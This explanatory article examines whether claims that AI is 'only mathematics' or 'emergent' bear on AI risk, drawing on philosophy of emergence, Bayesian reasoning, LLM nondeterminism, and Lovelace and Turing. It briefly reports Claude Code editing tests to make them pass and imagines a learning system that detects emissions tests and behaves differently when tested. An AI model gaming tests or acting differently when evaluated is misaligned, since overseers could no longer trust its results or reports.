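# The tautology objection: does it matter for AI risk that a system's behaviour is determined by its parts?

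## The objection: what is true of every system cannot show that one is dangerous

The tautology objection is a reply to a kind of argument made on both sides of the debate about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). The debate is about whether AI systems, above all future ones more capable than people, could do harm on a very large scale, and whether their builders could prevent it. Some arguments in it start from a fact about one system, such as what it did in a test. The objection targets arguments that start from a general truth about how wholes relate to their parts. Strictly, a tautology is a statement true by its logical form, like "either it will rain or it will not". Here it means, more loosely, a truth so general that it rules nothing out in the dispute. The name is a label for a family of replies that several writers have made in their own words.

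The reassuring argument is that an AI is under control because it is only mathematics, and its output follows from its numbers by fixed rules. The Columbia University statistician Cynthia Rush gave a mild version on the panel in the American Museum of Natural History's *Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate Videos* (2026). She said that AI was "still math at the bottom" and that she therefore found it hard to see it becoming so dangerous, at least in the short term.

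The opposing, alarming argument is that an AI is out of control because it is emergent, meaning that the whole does things that none of its parts does and that nobody wrote into it. This argument relies on a link between predictability and control. Kim writes in *What Is Emerging in Artificial Intelligence Systems* that writers on emergence tend to treat limited predictability as bringing limited control.

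Against the reassuring argument, the objection has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The parts of any physical system, together with their arrangement, the laws they obey and the inputs they receive, fix what the system does.
2. Some physical systems are dangerous and some are not.
3. So the fact that a system's parts fix what it does cannot show, on its own, whether that system is dangerous.

The objection answers the alarming argument by replacing premise 1 with "any system made of many interacting parts has properties that the parts lack". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk, supplied that premise in *The Futility of Emergence*, an essay on the Read the Sequences site. He noted that a common definition of emergence, on which high-level behaviour arises from the interaction of many low-level elements, literally covers everything larger than a quark. Calling a market crash emergent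 in this sense therefore doesn't explain why the market crashed. The computer scientist John Rushby states the other premise in his slides, *Emergent Misbehavior*: "There's good emergence and bad". Kim's everyday examples of emergence include ice patterns and flocking birds, while Rushby's include phantom traffic jams.

*Aren't AIs "just math"?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replies to "only mathematics". It argues that calling an AI just math is like calling a human being just biochemistry. A joke picture on the page advises people attacked by a tiger to remember that it is only atoms and biochemical reactions.

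A similar argument is made about thought rather than danger. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, describe a "Redescription Fallacy", the inference that a system cannot have some mental capacity because its workings can be described in more mundane terms. By that reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings. They argue that the critic needs evidence that a system fitting the description lacks the capacity in question. Likewise, someone who says that mathematics is safe would have to show that no machine running on arithmetic can do serious harm, which is a much stronger claim than that the machine runs on arithmetic.

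### Parts, levels and determination

The piano is a good place to see what premise 1 amounts to. A player presses three keys. Levers throw three hammers at three sets of strings, each string vibrates at a rate that depends on its length, weight and tension, and the listener hears a chord. Hammers and strings belong to a lower level of description, chords and tunes to a higher one. No string is a chord. Yet nobody has to add anything to the strings to get the chord: the same piano in the same condition, with the same keys pressed in the same way, gives the same sound. That is determination. (Philosophers have a related notion, supervenience, on which the higher level cannot differ unless something at the lower level does. Some also defend strong emergence, the idea that certain properties of a whole could not be deduced even from complete knowledge of its parts.)

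Suppose somebody asks whether the piano is in tune. It is true that its strings fix its sound, but this doesn't help, because it is equally true of a badly tuned piano. Knowing the tension of this piano's strings would help, and that is also a fact about its parts. The objection is only to relying on the fact about parts that is true of every piano.

A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, consists of a very long list of stored numbers, called weights, and a recipe of arithmetic that combines them with its inputs. Suppose one unit of a network has inputs 2 and 3, with weights 4 and −1. The unit multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results, which gives 8 − 3 = 5. It passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, so here it passes on 5. If the first weight were 1 instead of 4, the same recipe and inputs would give −1, and the unit would pass on zero.

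A language model, the kind of network inside a chatbot, does this with ten billion to a trillion adjustable numbers, or weights, according to Millière and Buckner. The program cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns them into numbers. It then calculates a probability for every token that could come next. For "The cat is on the", the most likely token might be "mat". Nobody picks the weights by hand. They start out random, and training adjusts them slightly over billions of steps to bring the model's predictions closer to the tokens that actually came next. After training, the weights stay fixed while people use the model.

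Premise 1 holds even though chatbots can answer the same question differently on two occasions. The network computes only the probabilities of possible tokens. Separate software then uses them to pick a token, often with a random draw, which is one more input.

That further software also matters because it affects what a product can do. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, argues that a deployed product includes not only its network but also standing instructions, filters, document stores and tools that the network's output can trigger. GeneGPT, a language model with access to genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions on which models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Lin notes that the system has changed even though the predictor has not, and concludes that claims about capability or risk should specify the whole deployed system.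 The description in premise 1 should therefore include the product's other parts and their arrangement, since the weights alone do not determine what it does.

Lin's example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model whose weights anyone can download, illustrates the objection within AI. In the official app, the model refuses to answer questions about the 1989 Tiananmen protests or gives the party line. Its makers built the censorship partly into the weights and partly into filters around them. Outside groups then retrained the model or edited its weights directly, and reported versions that answered such questions while keeping most of their other abilities. The censored and uncensored versions are all arithmetic on weights, so that description cannot distinguish them. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) applies the same logic to an experiment, arguing that next-token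 prediction is common to all language models and so does not explain why three models with different training produced different results.

### What would count as evidence

The objection so far is that a premise true of every system does not settle whether one of them is dangerous. A stronger version, which needs a little probability theory, is that the premise does not even make danger more or less likely.

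The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a chance of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how probable that evidence is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, connects the two:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

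Prior odds are the odds before the evidence, and posterior odds are the odds after it. A likelihood ratio above 1 raises the odds and one below 1 lowers them. A ratio of exactly 1 leaves them unchanged, as the University of Dundee's teaching text *Updating odds* explains. Yudkowsky's *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (2016) gives a medical example in which one patient is sick for every four who are healthy, and a test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy. The likelihood ratio is 90% divided by 30%, or 3, so a positive result raises the odds of sickness from 1:4 to 3:4.

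We can do a similar calculation for AI, in which every number is invented. If 100 of 500 AI systems are dangerous and the other 400 are safe, the prior odds that a system picked at random is dangerous are 1 to 4. The table shows the effect of learning one more fact about that system.

| What one learns | True of how many of the 100 dangerous systems | True of how many of the 400 safe systems | Likelihood ratio | Posterior odds | Chance of danger |
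|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its parts fix its behaviour | 100 | 400 | 1 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| It fails a safety test | 60 | 24 | 10 | 10 to 4 | 71% |
| It passes the same test | 40 | 376 | 0.43 | 0.43 to 4 | 10% |
| It is complex, in some narrow sense | 100 | 320 | 1.25 | 1.25 to 4 | 24% |

Suppose 100 of 500 systems are dangerous, so the odds that a given system is dangerous are 1 to 4. The statement "its parts fix its behaviour" is true of every system, dangerous or safe, so it leaves those odds unchanged. A test that 60% of the dangerous systems and 6% of the safe ones fail does change them, because a dangerous system is ten times as likely to fail. Of the 84 systems that fail, 60 are dangerous, or about 71%. A pass is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, since about one in ten of the systems that pass is dangerous.

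The last row is there because of a weakness in the objection as people often put it. The objection depends on Premise 1, because a fact that holds of every system must be equally probable under both hypotheses. Premise 2, that some systems are dangerous and some are not, is not enough on its own. Some smokers get lung cancer and some do not, yet smoking is still very good evidence about who will. A defender of the alarming argument can therefore avoid the objection by giving "complex" or "emergent" a narrower meaning that fits only some systems. The likelihood ratio may then differ from 1, but the defender must still estimate how much more often the label fits dangerous systems than safe ones, which can't be read off the word itself. The reassuring side needs the same kind of estimate if it claims, for instance, that language models do an especially harmless sort of mathematics.

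A ratio of 1 also limits what the objection can show. It leaves the odds unchanged, whether they started at 1 to 4, as in the example, or at 1 to 1,000 or 50 to 1. The objection therefore removes an argument without showing whether AI is safe or dangerous. Somebody who says "it is only mathematics, so it is safe" may well be right that it is safe, even though the reason they give doesn't support that conclusion.

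The page on "just math" lists things that AIs already do, such as writing poetry and playing chess, as grounds for doubting that being made of math will stop them from doing more complex things tomorrow. This is a fair answer to the reassuring argument, but it gives no reason to expect that AIs will do those more complex things. That requires other evidence, and Soares offered some in the museum debate. He said that when Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, is asked to write a program that passes certain tests, it sometimes edits the tests to make them easier. One can argue about how much this proves, but it could have been otherwise, so it can change an estimate of the risk. Rush added that "there's a lot of steps" between present systems and catastrophe, which is also a claim about the world that could turn out false.

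### Five questions that the dispute runs together

Both arguments get from a truism to a verdict by treating several questions as if they were one:

1. Do the parts, their arrangement, the laws and the inputs determine what the system does?
2. Can anyone predict what it will do, in time for the prediction to be of use?
3. Does anyone understand why it does it, in terms of the causes inside it?
4. Can people control it, that is, use the inputs they have to bring it to the states they want?
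5. Is it dangerous, that is, likely enough to do serious harm in the setting where it runs?

The reassuring argument is that a system's behaviour is determined by its parts, so we can control it, and it is therefore not dangerous. The alarming argument usually starts from the premise that we cannot predict or understand the system, infers that we cannot control it, and concludes that it is dangerous.

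Ordinary cases show that whether a system is determined by its parts, predictable, understood, controllable or safe are separate questions. The roll of a die follows from the throw and the table, but nobody there can predict it, and it hurts no one. People may be able to predict and understand the path of a boulder rolling towards a village but be unable to stop it. A tiger consists entirely of biochemical processes, and a person in its cage can predict the pounce well enough but is still in danger. Yampolskiy (2019) observes in *Unpredictability of AI* that people can usually predict the outcome of common physical processes without knowing what particular atoms do. Lieber Institute West Point's *Responsible AI Symposium*, writing about military AI, notes that a system can become less predictable in its fine detail and more reliable overall. People can also sometimes get a system to do what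 they want, at least within limits, without understanding it. For example, they trained neural networks to play good chess without knowing how the networks did it.

The list does not include whether a machine truly thinks. In *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, Aaronson treats that question as logically distinct from the empirical questions of whether AI will surpass people or take over from them. Someone could deny that any machine will ever think and still expect machines to take over, or believe that machines will think and expect no takeover. Aaronson uses "Justaism" for the habit of calling a model "justa" next-token predictor and concluding that an AI takeover is fantasy.

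The five questions are still related. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes predictability as "highly intertwined with, but separate from" safety, explainability and control. Yampolskiy, who is among the most pessimistic writers on the subject, likewise says in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that unpredictability is related to unexplainability but not the same thing. In his earlier paper, he holds that unpredictability would defeat certain standard safety tools when people apply them to advanced systems. That may be so, but anyone who argues on this basis that unpredictable systems can't be controlled has to defend the claim about those particular tools and systems.

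## Determination: whether the claim about parts and wholes is a tautology

The objection needs a premise that is true of every system, safe or dangerous, and "the parts determine the whole" is supposed to be that premise. People mean at least four different things by it:

1. True by definition: "the parts" is short for everything that goes into fixing what the whole does, including the components, their arrangement, their interactions and the laws.
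2. Supervenience: two systems cannot differ as wholes without some difference in their parts.
3. Deducibility in principle: someone who knew everything about the parts, and could calculate without limit, could work out what the whole will do.
4. Predictability in practice: real people, with the knowledge and computers they have, can work it out in time.

Only the claim that is true by definition is strictly a tautology. Replacing the word "parts" with its definition turns the claim into "whatever fixes what the whole does fixes what the whole does", which is undeniable but adds nothing to our knowledge of a machine. The other three claims could be false, and each is stronger than the one before. A difference in the whole may always go with a difference in the parts even though nobody could derive one from the other. Even if a derivation exists, it may be one that nobody could ever finish.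 The physicist Philip Anderson, whom Hu (2012) quotes in *Emergence*, held that the ability to reduce everything to simple laws does not imply the ability to rebuild the universe from them.

How close premise 1 of the objection is to a definition depends mostly on what counts as "the laws" that the parts obey. If the phrase covers only laws that physicists can find by studying the parts, the premise is a substantial claim about nature. If it covers any law at all, including special laws for one kind of whole, very little could contradict the premise, though chance still could. On most interpretations of quantum mechanics, the laws fix only the probabilities of some events, so the premise has to be about probabilities too.

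### Supervenience

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005), a set of properties A supervenes on a set B if and only if no two things can differ in their A-properties without also differing in their B-properties. The entry's example is a forger who copies a painting by El Greco down to the last molecule. The copy must have the same shapes and colours as the original, so these supervene on the arrangement of the molecules. Authorship and price don't supervene on that arrangement, because the copy is still a forgery and worth much less.

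Danger, like price, supervenes on a thing together with its surroundings, not on the thing alone. The same program may be harmless on an isolated computer and dangerous when it runs a chemical plant.

The "cannot" in the definition may rest on logic or, in a weaker sense, on a law of nature. As a matter of logic, two perfect spheres cannot differ in surface area without differing in volume. Two metals at the same temperature cannot differ in how well they conduct electricity without differing in how well they conduct heat, but only because a law of nature links the two, and one can imagine a world with a different law.

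The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in his online notebook *Emergent Properties*, needs only a few lines to turn supervenience into ordinary mathematics. If the high-level state supervenes on the low-level state, one low-level state can never go with two different high-level states. So each low-level state has exactly one high-level state to go with it, and the high-level state H is a function of the low-level state L:

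H = f(L)

The relation runs one way because a function can have the same value for many inputs. The unit in the earlier example had inputs 2 and 3 and weights 4 and −1, and its output was 5. Weights of 1 and 1 would also have given 5. So although the inputs and weights determine the output, someone who knows only the inputs and output cannot work out the weights.

Two units, one with weights 4 and −1 and the other with weights 1 and 1, both give 5 for inputs 2 and 3. For inputs 3 and 2, the first gives 10 and the second still gives 5. A tester who tried only the first pair of inputs would think the units were the same. Similarly, two language models can give identical answers throughout a safety test and behave differently elsewhere.

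Supervenience is also a rather thin relation. By definition, every property supervenes on itself, and the encyclopedia points out that being identical to oneself supervenes on being an antique, since no two things can differ in self-identity. A true supervenience claim describes a pattern without explaining why it holds. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes an early worry among philosophers that supervenience might only be a sign that one thing determines another, rather than the determination itself. Showing that a chatbot's answers supervene on its weights and inputs does not explain any of the answers.

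### Broad's denial

The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad accepted that parts determine wholes but denied that anyone could always deduce the wholes from the parts. John Stuart Mill had taken a step towards this view in *A System of Logic* (1843), where he distinguished two ways causes combine. When two people push a cart, the joint effect is the sum of the separate effects. Chemistry seemed different. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, zinc and hydrogen chloride react to form hydrogen and zinc chloride, a compound with properties that neither starting substance has. Mill held that such effects follow their own "heteropathic" laws, which add to the basic physical laws without replacing them. He was thinking of causes that produce effects over time, whereas Broad, according to an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on emergence, was concerned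 with how a whole relates to its parts at one moment.

Broad (1925), in *The Mind and Its Place in Nature*, considered a whole that consists of components A, B and C in an arrangement R. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* quotes the two conditions on which he called a property of such a whole emergent:

- The components in their arrangement "completely determined" the property: it appears whenever they are combined in that way and never otherwise.
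- Nobody could deduce the property, "even in theory", from the most complete knowledge of A, B and C in isolation or in other wholes.

If both conditions hold, the law connecting the arrangement with the property does not follow from any other law. Broad called such laws "unique and ultimate". Researchers could discover one only by examining wholes of that kind, and the sciences would form a hierarchy instead of a single system.

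This was a reasonable view to hold in 1925, when chemists knew the properties of many compounds but had no general way to derive them from the elements. It began to lose support soon afterwards, and the encyclopedia cites quantum chemistry and molecular biochemistry as the most notable reasons. Quantum mechanics supplied laws for electrons and nuclei that hold both inside and outside compounds. Chemists could use these laws to calculate why atoms form the bonds they do, so they no longer needed a separate basic law for each compound.

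If deducibility in principle were a tautology, Broad would have contradicted himself by denying it, and logic alone could have refuted him. Refuting him instead took new physics, which settles only the cases it applies to. Some philosophers still defend strong emergence for consciousness and free will. Shalizi, who calls himself a reductionist, agrees that one real case would disprove universal reductionism. But he doesn't see how anyone could establish one, because a property that nobody has deduced so far might still be deduced later.

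Broad could have accepted premise 1 if "the laws" included his special laws for wholes. In Shalizi's notation, Broad believed that there is a function from the arrangement of the parts to the property of the whole, but that people can learn that function only by looking at the wholes. So he rejected the inference from "its parts fix what it does" to "we could work out from its parts what it will do". That inference turned out to be correct for most of chemistry, but it still needed evidence.

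### Two particles that differ only as a pair

In quantum physics, the states of the parts, taken separately, do not always fix the state of the whole. Suppose that measuring either of two particles gives 0 or 1. Quantum mechanics describes the pair by assigning each joint result (00, 01, 10 or 11) a number called an amplitude, whose squared size is the probability of that result. A second kind of measurement gives + or −. For an electron's spin, the first kind measures along a vertical direction and the second along a horizontal one.

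The table gives the four Bell states, named after the physicist John Bell.

| State of the pair | Both measured for 0 or 1 | Both measured for + or − | Either particle alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| (00 + 11)/√2 | Always agree | Always agree | 50:50 in any measurement |
| (00 − 11)/√2 | Always agree | Always disagree | 50:50 in any measurement |
| (01 + 10)/√2 | Always disagree | Always agree | 50:50 in any measurement |
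| (01 − 10)/√2 | Always disagree | Always disagree | 50:50 in any measurement |

The last column follows from a short calculation. The state of a single particle is its density matrix, a square of four numbers from which physicists can predict every measurement on that particle. To find this matrix for the first particle in (00 + 11)/√2, physicists multiply the state by itself, which gives four terms of size ½: 00 with 00, 00 with 11, 11 with 00, and 11 with 11. They then remove the second particle by keeping only the terms in which its digit matches, namely 00 with 00 and 11 with 11. The resulting matrix has ½ for 0 and ½ for 1 on its diagonal, and zeros elsewhere.

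The minus sign in (00 − 11)/√2 affects only the two discarded terms, so the answer is the same. For the two states with 01 and 10, the remaining terms are 01 with 01 and 10 with 10, which again give ½ and ½. The same reasoning gives the same matrix for the second particle. Therefore no experiment on one particle alone can tell the four states apart, although experiments on both particles of many such pairs can.

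As with particles in a Bell state, knowing that each of two ordinary coins lands heads half the time leaves open whether the coins always match. But in any single throw each coin also shows a face, and the two faces determine whether they match. In standard quantum mechanics, a particle in a Bell state has no further property of its own that corresponds to the coin's face. David Bohm's rival version of the theory gives each particle a definite position, but how the particles move then depends on the state of the pair as a whole.

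So "the states of the parts fix the state of the whole" is false if one takes the parts separately. The usual remedy is to describe the parts together at the lower level. Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, grants that entanglement, the link between such particles, makes the whole more than the sum of its parts in an obvious sense, but adds that the whole is still no more than its density matrix, a huge array of numbers that changes according to an equation. Shalizi likewise finds it odd not to treat the quantum state of all the particles together as the lower level.

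This is a sensible way to do physics, but the state of a pair is not a fact about either particle alone. Someone who counts it among "the parts" is closer to making the claim that is true by definition. The example affects only the wording of the premise, since present AI systems don't compute with entangled particles.

### Programs, and what counts as part of a language model

For a computer program, nobody has to settle these questions about nature, because engineers build computers so that the claim holds. At each step the processor reads an instruction and some stored bits, and its design fixes which bits it writes next. The starting state and the inputs therefore fix the bits after one step, those fix the bits after two steps, and so on. Anyone who has the program, its starting state and its inputs can also deduce the output in principle, by running a copy or working through the steps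 with pencil and paper. The output therefore cannot be strongly emergent, whether or not a program could have experiences. The claim is still not a tautology, because stray radiation can flip a bit in a chip, and the output then no longer follows from the program.

The guarantee holds only if the list of what goes in is complete. For a language model in use, people tend to list the weights and the prompt (the text the user supplies). This leaves out, among other things, the random draw that picks each token. The software usually computes its random-looking numbers from a starting number, the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence, so the seed belongs among the parts. Users can also avoid the draw by setting the model's "temperature", which controls how much chance enters the choice of tokens, to zero. The software then always takes the most probable token, so one would expect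 the same prompt to give the same answer every time.

A language model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. For Thinking Machines Lab's 2025 study *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. Each answer was 1,000 tokens long. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

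Computers store the numbers in a network with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. A machine that keeps three digits would round 1230 + 4 back to 1230, and adding another 4 would again give 1230. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 1230 + 8, which rounds to 1240. The lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

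Rounding would not make the results vary if the machine always added numbers in the same order. When the lab multiplied the same two grids of numbers a thousand times on a graphics chip (GPU), the kind of processor on which most AI runs, the results were identical to the last bit. The lab found that the variation in language models does not come from the GPU's many cores finishing their work in an unpredictable order, which is a common explanation.

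The batch does vary. A server processes many users' requests together for speed, and the size of the batch depends on how many people are using the service at the time. The server adds numbers in an order suited to the batch size, so strangers' requests can change the last digits of the numbers used to compute someone's answer. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how these small errors spread through the layers of the network and from one token to the next. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that they matter when the two highest-scoring tokens are nearly tied, since a difference in the last digit can then change which one is selected. Every later token depends on that selection.

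*The Token Not Taken* (2026) accordingly treats the two sources of variation separately. A fixed seed makes the random draws repeatable, while removing the numerical variation requires routines whose results do not depend on the batch. He wrote such routines, and with them all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The routines are slower; in a test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, adopted the routines with an average slowdown of about 34%. SGLang also lets users set a seed for each request, which makes answers repeatable even above temperature zero.

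The study describes the server as deterministic, although its individual users see nondeterministic behaviour. Supervenience makes this less puzzling. The answer supervenes on the weights and the prompt together with other factors, including the seed, the routines, the hardware and the batch, so two runs with the same weights and prompt can still give different answers. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) summarises work which found that the type and number of GPUs and the format of the stored numbers also change a model's answers, and even its accuracy, when the software always picks the top token.

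The figure of 80 answers comes from one prompt and one model, so it is not an estimate of how often this happens in general. It does show that a tester who runs a prompt once at temperature zero has seen only one of the answers that users may get. Routines that remove the variation make such tests easier to repeat, but they do not make the model safer, because a model that gives dangerous instructions will then give the same ones every time.

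### Aaronson and Hoel on higher-level causes

Someone who accepts that the parts fix everything may still think that higher levels have causal powers of their own. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel tries to make this idea exact in *When the Map Is Better Than the Territory*, which argues that a coarse description of a system, which lumps many detailed states together, can be more informative about causes and effects than a complete description. He calls this "causal emergence". Aaronson replied in 2017.

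Aaronson presents the argument with a system that has eight states. From any of states 1 to 7 it moves to state 1, and from state 8 it stays in state 8. Hoel's measure is the amount of information that the starting state gives about the final state, on the assumption that every starting state is equally likely. The unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. For the eight detailed states the measure is

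7/8 × log₂(8/7) + 1/8 × log₂ 8 ≈ 0.54 bits

If we group states 1 to 7 as A and call state 8 B, then A always leads to A, and B to B. If A and B are equally likely at the start, the starting state gives one bit of information about the final one. The coarse description appears more informative than the detailed one.

Aaronson answers that the two calculations start from different assumptions. If the eight detailed states are equally likely, A has a probability of 7/8, not 1/2, and the coarse description also gives 0.54 bits. If A and B are equally likely instead, both descriptions give 1 bit. Someone who knows the exact state can always tell whether it belongs to A or B, so they can predict the future at least as well as someone who knows only the coarse description.

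Hoel justifies his choice, in a passage Aaronson quotes, by saying that the probabilities in his measure represent what an experimenter does to the system, and that nature may also act on a system in such a pattern. Someone with a switch between A and B can bring about either outcome at will, so an even split is a natural assumption for that person. Picking one of the eight detailed states at random mostly wastes the choice, because seven of them have the same effect. Aaronson published a five-page response from Hoel with his own post, but kept to his view that a fair comparison has to derive the coarse probabilities from the detailed ones.

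Aaronson is right about prediction, since a person who has the full description can always compute the coarse one from it. Hoel's measure is more useful for deciding how to intervene in a machine, because it reflects how many of the available settings affect the outcome. But the full description already contains this information, so the measure does not reveal a cause beyond the parts.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about what should surprise anyone. Aaronson says that he scratched his nose because it itched, and also that the particles in his nose and the laws of physics determine what it does, "at least probabilistically". Reductionists accept both statements and see no conflict between them, which is why they can find their opponents' claims "both wrong and vacuously correct at the same time". A useful explanation of why air travel in the United States has become so bad will be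 about politics or economics, not quarks. Similarly, a useful explanation of why a chatbot refused a request may be that its makers trained it to refuse requests of that kind.

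## "Only mathematics": the argument that AI must be under control

Since a computer's program, starting state and inputs fix its output, someone who calls an AI "only mathematics" is starting from something true. The trouble comes from what they add to it. Set out in full, the reassuring argument has two premises, and people use the second in three versions:

1. The system only performs arithmetic, or only follows its program.
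2. Arithmetic is harmless; or people understand arithmetic; or a programmer commands whatever a program does.
3. So the system is harmless, or people understand it, or its programmer has it under control.

Three words change meaning between the premises and the conclusion, but each version of the argument seems to follow because the same words appear in both.

The argument uses "only" in two senses. The computer that guides a missile only performs arithmetic, in the sense that nothing else goes on in its chips, and premise 1 is true in that sense. The step to "harmless" requires "only" to mean that the results are also limited to the sort of thing people associate with sums, such as a total at the bottom of a bill. The results of the missile computer's arithmetic are not limited in this way, because they steer a weapon.

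"Programmed" can mean that the program caused an action, or that a programmer intended it. Programs cause every software fault, but programmers intend hardly any of them.

"Control" can mean that a program determines what a machine does, with each step following from the one before, or that people can direct the machine. When a car's accelerator jams, the mechanism still determines every movement, but the driver can't stop.

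### Lovelace and Turing

The idea that a machine does only what people tell it to is older than electronic computers. In 1843 Ada Lovelace translated an article by Luigi Menabrea about the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose calculating machine that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. In her *Notes by the Translator*, she wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and that it "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform".

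She wanted to keep readers from exaggerating the engine's powers, not to argue that it was safe, and she warned that people who find they have overrated a thing tend to underrate it next. Elsewhere in the notes she rejects something close to "only arithmetic". She writes that many people wrongly imagine the engine's processes must be arithmetical because its results are numbers. The engine could combine its quantities as if they were letters or any other symbols, and it might even compose elaborate music if someone managed to express the relations between musical pitches as operations. She also grants that the punched cards carrying the instructions "may give it wrong orders" although the mechanism itself never slips.

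Lovelace also did not think that people who order a calculation must know its result in advance. She thought much of the engine's value lay in producing results that nobody had. Her example was the motion of the Moon. Astronomers had calculated about 295 numbers to describe disturbances in its path, but they agreed exactly on only 101 and disagreed on whether fourteen others were positive or negative.

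Turing (1950) answered "Lady Lovelace's Objection" in the article that introduced his test for machine intelligence. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that the evidence available to her gave no reason to think a machine could originate anything, but that isn't evidence that no machine can. The Analytical Engine was universal, meaning that with enough storage and speed, a suitable program could make it imitate any other digital machine. So if any digital machine can originate something, the Analytical Engine could have too.

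He then considered a variant, the claim that a machine can never surprise anyone. He reported that machines often surprised him, usually because he had worked out what to expect in a hurry and got it wrong. He thought the variant rested on the mistaken assumption that when a fact comes to mind, all its consequences come with it. He had put a small program on the Manchester computer, using 1,000 units of storage, that answered one sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the reply to a number they had not tried.

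The fullest modern defence of the reassuring argument is *No Ghost in the Machine*, an essay by Mark Halpern, who joined IBM's programming research division in 1957. Lovelace wrote that the engine can do whatever we know how to order it to do, but she didn't write that it can do only that. Halpern accuses Turing of taking advantage of the missing "only", and thinks it obvious that she meant both. He is probably right about what she meant, since her previous sentence denies the engine any originality. But the reply about surprise holds even if the machine only carries out its program, because people may know little about what that program will produce.

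Near the end of the article, Turing suggests that instead of writing a program for an adult mind, people might write a simple one and teach it. He expects that the teacher will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", but still able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. Ordinary programmers, by contrast, try to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Turing concludes that it seems strange to insist that a machine that learns can only do what we know how to order it to do.

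A reader might object that a machine's rules cannot change, since they are supposed to describe everything it will ever do. His answer is that the basic rules stay fixed while learning changes less permanent ones, much as a constitution stays in force while other laws change. In a neural network, the fixed rules are the sequence of arithmetic operations and the training procedure, which programmers write, while the weights change during training.

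### What the programmer knows

In *Demystifying artificial intelligence* (2016), the mathematician John D. Cook wrote, "Computers do what we tell them to do. Period." His example is a one-line program that prints 24 × 7. The number 168 appears nowhere in the program, but nobody would say that the computer came up with it unprogrammed, because the programmer asked for it indirectly. In his view, AI adds more indirection. He recommends that when people hear that a computer did something "without being programmed", they mentally insert the word "directly".

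This is good advice against mystification. It also shows where the argument for control goes wrong. As the instructions become more indirect, the programmer can know less about the result, even though "we told it to" remains true.

A person who writes 24 × 7 can work out the answer, 168, on paper in a few seconds. Turing used a harder problem, for another purpose: find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. A program can solve this by trying 51, then 52, and so on, until it reaches 81, since 8 + 1 = 9 and 9 × 9 = 81. The program's author may not have known the answer, but knew exactly what condition the answer had to meet.

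Cook also describes software vendors who claimed that their program had "discovered" the equation of a pendulum's motion. The program had searched a stock of mathematical curves for the best fit to the data. The vendors had chosen the curves, including sines and cosines, and the measure of success. Given those choices, the data determined the result.

When programmers train a program to recognise cats in photographs, they choose the examples and the measure of success, but not the features it relies on. Halpern points out that the program might rely on a single pixel in the upper right corner that happened to be lit in every cat picture in the training set. It would then be following its instructions perfectly without having learned anything about cats.

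People can instruct a computer so indirectly that it does the opposite of what they wanted. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and behave differently on the road. A post on the website of Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists, mentions an earlier suggestion that a learning algorithm could have developed similar cheating by itself, if switching behaviour during tests had improved its results. Nobody would have written that rule or wanted it, but on Cook's usage, people would still have told the computer to cheat.

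That post also shows that the premise doesn't settle whether AI is safe. It describes the new methods of AI as "still just algorithms conceived and implemented by humans" and mocks the fear that machines will take over. But it also argues that algorithms have limits, programs have bugs and data contain errors, so the danger is that people will trust machines with decisions and the machines will get them wrong. At the time, Google's translator gave "Alex loves Natasha" for a Russian sentence that meant Natasha loves Alex. The post asks readers to imagine the same mistake in a message about which country has attacked which. It also asks them to worry about autonomous weapons because those, too, might simply go wrong.

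Starting from the idea that AI is "just algorithms", one writer offers reassurance and another warns about faulty software. Translation has since improved, so the post's example no longer holds, but software can still make errors. The post closes by claiming that the most menacing risk is software that does not work. The imagined cheating car is harder to fit into that claim, because it works very well by the measure its makers gave it.

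Turing distinguished "errors of functioning", in which a fault makes a machine depart from its design, from "errors of conclusion", in which a machine working as designed gives a false or unsuitable result. An error of conclusion can arise only once someone attaches a meaning to the output. A program can print "0 = 1" over and over without any hardware fault. The claim that computers do what we tell them rules out errors of functioning, at least when the chips are sound. Most worries about AI concern errors of conclusion or, worse still, output that does what someone with bad intentions meant it to do.

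Halpern accepts much of this. He writes that robots will do exactly what people have told them to, which isn't necessarily what people want. If a designer puts enough layers of processing between what a robot detects and what it does, he says, it may become impossible to foresee how the robot will handle a particular situation. He adds that an action may horrify the programmer who caused it. Still, he calls the fear of robots "getting away from us" baseless.

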